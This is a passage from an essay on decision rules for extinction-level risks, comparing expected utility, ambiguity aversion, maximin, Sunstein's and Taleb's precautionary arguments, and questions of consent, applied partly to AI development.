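Buchak's theory still requires a probability for each outcome, but people also seem to care how well they know the odds, as in an example Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. The chances of drawing red and black from the second urn add up to 100%, so they can't both be below 50%, and the preference must come from ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds.

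An ambiguity-averse evaluator might judge each option by the least favourable probability that the evidence allows. If the project's chance of causing extinction could be anything from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, this rule gives 80,000 expected deaths, even if the evaluator's mean probability is one in a million. A milder rule averages the two ends of the range and gives 40,400. An evaluator who thinks the mean is little better than a guess may want this extra caution, while one who trusts their own credences has no reason to adopt either rule. Anyone who does adopt one has to decide which probabilities are plausible enough to include.

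Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. If the project could cause extinction and the other options could not, maximin would reject the project whatever its benefits and however small the risk. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule suited only unusual situations, in which people can't rely on probabilities, have little to gain beyond what the safe option guarantees, and couldn't accept the worst outcomes of the other options. A project that might cure serious diseases doesn't meet the second condition, because people could gain a lot from it.

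In most real choices, every option could lead to extinction. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo led to the First World War. All the options then have the same worst outcome, so maximin can't choose between them. Picking the option with the lowest probability of extinction would break the tie, but this rule would require giving up any benefit, however large, to lower that probability by 1 in 10³⁰.

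Cass Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle is more flexible. Under its mildest form, regulators should take the expected value of an unlikely catastrophe seriously, as expected utility already does. Stronger forms add a margin of safety, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim, and move closer to maximin when the probabilities are unknown. Sunstein also wants regulators to count the costs of precautions. He has argued that cruder precautionary principles forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak also proposes an alternative that counts those costs. It gives worse consequences more weight but still gives better ones some.

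To compare the rules, suppose the probability that a new technology causes extinction is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, and the evaluator's mean estimate is 1 in a million. In the right-hand column, humanity also faces a different, well-understood risk of 1 in 500,000, which the technology would remove.

| Rule | If forgoing the technology is safe | If forgoing it leaves a 1-in-500,000 risk |
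|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Build it if the benefits outweigh a one-in-a-million risk | Build it even without other benefits |
| Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² | Build it if the benefits outweigh a risk of two in a million | Build it even without other benefits |
| Least favourable probability | Build it if the benefits outweigh a 1-in-100,000 risk | Build it only if other benefits outweigh an extra risk of eight in a million |
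| Maximin | Don't build it | No advice |

Sunstein's principle could support either choice in the right-hand column, depending on the margin of safety. Regulators would forgo the technology if they treated its risk as more than double the mean to allow for the uncertainty. Ambiguity aversion favours the better-known risk, even when that risk comes from something new, so it would favour building the technology if the technology's risk were well understood and the risk of forgoing it were uncertain.

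### The argument from ruin

The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb rejects cost-benefit analysis for any harm that would leave no possibility of recovery. In a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, he and his colleagues argued that someone who repeatedly accepts a small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined, however favourable each gamble looks. If the running example's risk recurs independently every year, the probability of extinction within n years is

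1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with p = 1/1,000,000.

| Years | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

An expected-utility calculation that covers the whole period already includes this accumulation, without a special rule about ruin. Suppose humanity would otherwise last exactly a million years, all equally good. Running the project every year would reduce the expected number of years to about 632,000, so it would be worthwhile only if it made each remaining year at least 58% better. If humanity would otherwise last only 1,000 years, it would lose half a year in expectation, and a 0.05% improvement would be enough.

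Taleb's argument does work against an agency that looks at one year at a time, sees 8,000 expected deaths and approves the project again. Häggström warns against a similar mistake with AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he wouldn't halt AI development if it carried less than a 2% chance of causing extinction, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". If companies applied that limit to each new model separately, and each model carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk below 2%, the average risk per release would have to be no more than about 1 in 1,700.

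However, a risk can't be rejected just because it would eventually lead to extinction. Any constant risk would do so, including the risks people would face without the project, so a rule that forbade eventual ruin would forbid both going ahead with the project and abandoning it. If the background risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 years, and repeating the project every year would shorten that by about 100 years.

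Repeating a risk doesn't always make disaster certain. If the project's annual risk started at one in a million and fell by 1% each year, the total risk would never exceed 1 in 10,000. The total is also limited if the danger may not exist at all, as with RHIC.

### Risking other people's lives

A correct expected utility calculation may still not entitle anyone to act on it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström contrasts this driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release the AI model GPT-5 and had asked few, if any, of the 8 billion people it might endanger.

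If GPT-5 had the same one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone as the running example, Häggström would give the expected deaths serious weight. But he won't say that they make the risk forbidden, or how large the benefits would have to be to justify it.

The project's benefits could outweigh its risks but go to people who bear little of the risk. Suppose the project would earn its owners $200 billion. At $10 million per life, it imposes a risk worth $80 billion, so its benefits exceed its expected harm. But the owners would keep all the money while everyone else bore nearly all the risk. If the owners first paid each person $10, they would still be $120 billion ahead, and people who cared only about their own survival might agree to the project. Those who also cared about humanity's future would probably want more, and some would refuse at any price.

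Requiring everyone's agreement would stop almost any large project. Even if only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Häggström takes this problem from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who also thinks that consent shouldn't count as informed consent unless each person has a veto, because otherwise individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore settles for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

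A majority can't consent for everyone. If 60% of people approved the project, the other 3.2 billion would still face the risk against their will, and later generations would have no vote. But a worldwide vote would justify the project much better than the owners' calculation, and it would give the owners a reason to share the benefits.

One reply to the consent objection is that people impose risks on each other all the time. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a driver might run someone over, and that a person who catches a disease while playing outside could in principle start a pandemic that kills everyone. So an action can't be wrong just because it might kill people who haven't agreed to it. This is a good reply to an absolute ban on imposing such risks, but it is weaker against the running example, because drivers accept the same kind of risk from others,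 benefit from driving themselves, and follow traffic laws that their governments can change.

The other reply is that forgoing a technology also exposes people to risks they haven't agreed to. Bostrom makes this point about superintelligence, because without it people will go on dying of diseases it might cure. Someone who thinks it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one can still treat building a technology differently from forgoing it. But a government that bans a technology can't rely on that distinction as easily, because it is actively stopping people from getting help.

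If the technology in the earlier comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and forgoing it leaves a two-in-a-million chance, then whatever the government does, some people will face a risk they object to. Giving each of them a veto over both options would leave no permissible choice. They can still reasonably demand a say in the decision and an explanation of why the government chose one risk over the other.
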